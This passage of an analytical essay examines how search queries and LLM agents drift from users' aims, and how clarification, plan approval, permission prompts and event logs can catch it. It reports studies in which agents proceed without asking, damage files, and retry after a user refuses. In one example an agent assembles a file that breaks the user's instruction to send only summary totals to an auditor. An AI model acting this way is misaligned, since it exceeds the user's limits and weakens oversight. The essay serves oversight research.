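All of these studies hold the information need fixed. Bates (1989) challenges that assumption in *The design of browsing and berrypicking techniques for the online search interface*. In the 1960s, Gerard Salton developed a system that repeatedly improved a query using the user's feedback, but it worked on the assumption that the need stayed the same whatever the user learned. The rules of the experiment did not allow participants to change the question after reading some documents.

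According to Bates, real searches often don't work this way. People gather information a piece at a time from many places, like someone picking berries scattered across bushes, and each piece can change what they look for next. Bates cites studies that found this pattern mostly among academics using printed sources, and suggests it is common elsewhere too.

A changed query can therefore be correct. Someone who starts with "copper mines" might read about polluted rivers and decide to search for those instead. A system with a strong anchor would keep returning the search to a question the user had dropped. Test collections can't distinguish this change of mind from drift, because their relevance judgements are made for one fixed information need, so average precision falls in both cases.

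Search logs have a similar problem, because the wording of a revised question can't by itself show whether the user's aim has changed. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, collected conversations between three junior researchers and a deep research agent, which searches repeatedly and writes a long report. In 203 cases, a researcher reworded the question after reading an answer, and 176 of the final versions added information missing from the first. The most common additions were limits on scope, such as a time period or place, and precise technical terms. Wen and colleagues treat these as details that the researchers had left out. By Bates's account, some may have been new aims that came from reading the answer.

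### Three tests for revision and drift

Three questions can help separate a revised aim from a drifting query. Did the change come from something the user said (the source test)? Would the user accept the change when shown it (the endorsement test)? Could the system have learned it from its own results alone (the results test)? A yes to the last question is a reason for suspicion. Here the questions are applied to four cases.

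| Change | Traces to the user? | Would the user endorse it? | Available from results alone? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind feedback adds "Chile" to "copper mines" | No | Not if they want Zambia | Yes | Drift |
| The reader types "copper mine river pollution" | Yes | Yes | Yes | Revision |
| An agent turns the housing-fund question into one about withdrawal limits | Partly | Probably not | No | Drift |
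| An agent drops Kobe Bryant and searches for Steve Nash | The conditions do, the name doesn't | Yes, as a step | Yes | Neither |

The source test works well on the copper searches. The housing-fund case is harder because a misreading always starts from something the user said, here that they had left a company. The test must therefore cover whether the user's words support the change, as well as whether they prompted it.

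Part of this test can run automatically. Wen and colleagues traced each word in an agent's query to the first place it occurred: the user's question, earlier queries, retrieved documents or none of these. They then removed details from benchmark questions and gave both versions to three agents. With the vaguer questions, the agents' queries used less of the user's wording and more words with no visible source, which probably came from the model's own knowledge, and the first and last queries differed more. But word matching can't settle individual cases. It would flag "Steve Nash", a good search, and could approve a query that used the user's words in the wrong sense.

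The results test alone is wrong in three of the four cases. It would flag the useful search for Nash and also the reader's new question about pollution, because those words were in the documents. It would miss the housing-fund error, because the model made that guess before it had searched. A better test is whether the system could have made the change without the user, from its results or its own knowledge. If it could, the change is not evidence of what the user wants, though it may still be a sensible way to find it.

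Asking whether the user endorses a change is the test closest to the definition of drift, because users are the best authority on what they want. A user may even accept a change that began as a mistake. Someone who wanted to read about Zambia might see the Chilean documents and decide that Chile is more interesting. The search for Chile is then a revision. The test's practical weaknesses are that it takes the user's attention and that the answer depends on how the system asks.

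### What agents gain by asking

An agent needs to ask the user when a request allows several courses of action and the context doesn't show which one the user meant. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) defines an underspecified request in roughly these terms. By this definition, whether a request is underspecified depends on its context as well as its wording.

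The agents in Wen and colleagues' tests often failed to notice that a question lacked important information, and when they did notice, they often went ahead without asking. Their answers met fewer of the full question's requirements. Yet for the two agents whose citations the researchers checked, the sources supported the claims about as well as before. A check for invented facts would not have revealed that these reports answered the wrong question or only part of the right one.

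How early the agent gets the missing information matters a great deal. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) removed details from task instructions and supplied them at a set point in the run. The table shows results for tasks that take 6 to 20 actions with software tools. Each score is the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeds.

| When the agent gets the missing detail | Goal of the task | Source of the data |
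|---|---|---|
| From the start | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| 10% of the way through | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| 30% | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| 50% | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| 70% | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| 90% | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| Never | 0.40 | 0.33 |

In tasks this short, the 10% point comes after only one or two actions. An agent that learned the goal at that point did almost as well as one that knew it from the start, but by the 70% point the information no longer helped. Some details stay useful for longer. In code-repair tasks, learning a missing rule at the 90% point still raised the score from 0.56 to 0.68. Some of these averages come from very few tasks, so the overall pattern is more reliable than any one figure.

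These agents received correct information without having to ask. In 300 other sessions on office tasks, Gulati and colleagues let three models decide when to ask. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, and its first question came 43% of the way through on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. These are no longer the strongest models, but the two that asked did so too late to get most of the benefit of knowing the goal.

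Telling a model to ask more is not enough. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that models with such prompts either asked about every request or asked questions too vague to recover the missing detail. They treat when to ask and how to ask as separate skills and train each with its own reward. The reward for how to ask is based on

information gain = log P(correct answer, given the user's reply) − log P(correct answer, without it),

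where a fixed reference model supplies the probabilities. A question earns more if the reply makes the correct answer more likely. This requires knowing the correct answer, so the reward is available only in training.

More questions don't always help, either. In software tasks with a simulated user, *Asking What Matters* (2026) found that performance often levelled off or fell as agents asked more, partly because the extra replies filled the context with irrelevant information. The benchmark *LHAW* (2026) therefore reports improvement per question as well as total improvement. Kumaran and Allan weighed similar benefits and drawbacks of asking questions in search.

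### Approving plans

An agent can also show the user a plan that lists its subgoals, so the user could catch a bad one before the agent pursues it. The evidence that users do so is mixed. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), users repaired flawed plans but sometimes damaged good ones, and their oversight did not consistently improve the results. Users also followed some wrong plans because they were convincing. *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (2025) suggests that people who can ask for a revision may assume the planner has corrected itself, and so check the new version less critically.

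A plan approved at the start also can't cover subgoals the agent adopts later. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, compared agents that ask for confirmation only at the end with agents that also ask at selected earlier points. They chose these points by estimating the total time a user would spend checking, finding the mistake, correcting it and having the agent redo the work. Of 48 participants, 39 preferred the intermediate checks, which also cut the average time by 13.5%. In an earlier study with eight people, most disliked checking only at the end, but one said they would rather do the task themselves if every step needed checking.

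### How approval wears out

Many agents ask for permission before individual actions, and people soon stop reading the requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of plans. People may examine plans more carefully, though plans probably also contain more to disagree with.

In a more direct, controlled test, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring, and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a prompt to approve a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was replacing most prompts with that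 classifier, so it had an interest in the result. The testers also had less to lose than people working on their own projects.

Independent evidence supports this. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files, and problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt didn't make the command's effect clear. The reports only cover cases where something went wrong, so they can't show how often approval prevents harm. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns against treating repeated approval as growing trust, because it may only reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep working.

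Even a careful reader of these permission prompts could miss a changed subgoal, because each prompt covers a single command, and every command can be acceptable while the work as a whole goes beyond the task. One person interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests. The agent then tried another approach, and the person couldn't tell whether it still respected the limit they had tried to set.

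### Whose account the user sees

To judge a change, a user needs to know why the agent made it, and the easiest explanation to get is the agent's own. If the agent has misread the request, its explanation will probably repeat the mistake persuasively.

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) studied how explanations affect people who can't check an answer themselves. Participants judged eight AI answers, half of them wrong, to hard science and maths problems. Each group had 25 people.

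| What participants saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Answer and the model's reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Answer and an argument for it | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Answer and arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

An argument for the answer made people more likely to accept it, whether it was right or wrong. Only showing arguments for both sides clearly led people to accept fewer wrong answers and more right ones. The differences for wrong answers are small, and each group made only about 100 judgements of them. The paper concludes that showing the model's reasoning raises acceptance whether or not the answer is correct, but in these figures it did so only for right answers. None of the explanations came from an agent that had drifted during a task, so the study supports the concern only indirectly.

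Another approach is to show the user a record that the agent didn't write. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and later asks to send the auditor that file. The request looks harmless unless the user knows what is in the file. In the paper's experiment, 80 volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions.

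| What the reviewer saw | Approved bad requests | Approved good requests | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The same, plus the original instructions and a log of events | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with a statement of their combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

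A separate program recorded the events without using the agent's account of its own work. Most of the improvement came from adding facts, and the further gain from stating their combined effect could be due to chance. When a violation depended on a chain of several earlier steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 bad requests with each of the two fullest displays.

Even with the shortest description, these reviewers rejected 45% of bad requests, compared with 13.6% in Anthropic's test. One likely reason is that half the requests were bad, which kept people alert. Real approvals are mostly routine, so a better display may help less in practice. The better display also takes about twice as long to read, which is another reason to use it sparingly.

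### Confirming a changed subgoal

Asking about every new subgoal would soon produce the same fatigue. A narrower rule is to ask only when the new subgoal changes what would count as success and the user's words don't clearly support the change. The agent can replace Kobe Bryant with Steve Nash without asking, because the user still wants the player who fits the description. It should ask before replacing a question about recovering contributions with one about withdrawal rules, because a complete answer to the second could leave the first unanswered. The agent may not notice that it has misread the request, so a separate monitor should apply the rule.

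The wording of the question matters too. A user may give a quick yes to "Shall I look up the withdrawal rules?" A better question would quote the user's own words and offer a choice: "You asked about recovering contributions. Do you want to withdraw money from the fund, or claim contributions from your former employer?" The agent should ask before its first search, since Gulati and colleagues found that an agent gains most from learning the goal at the beginning.

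Nobody seems to have tested asking users for confirmation specifically when the subgoal changes. A useful experiment would count the bad changes that users approve, the good ones they reject and the questions they have to answer. It should also continue after the user replies, because an agent can lose an answer just as it can lose an instruction. Adding the reply to a separate list of the user's instructions, like the one Wang and colleagues kept, should reduce that risk.
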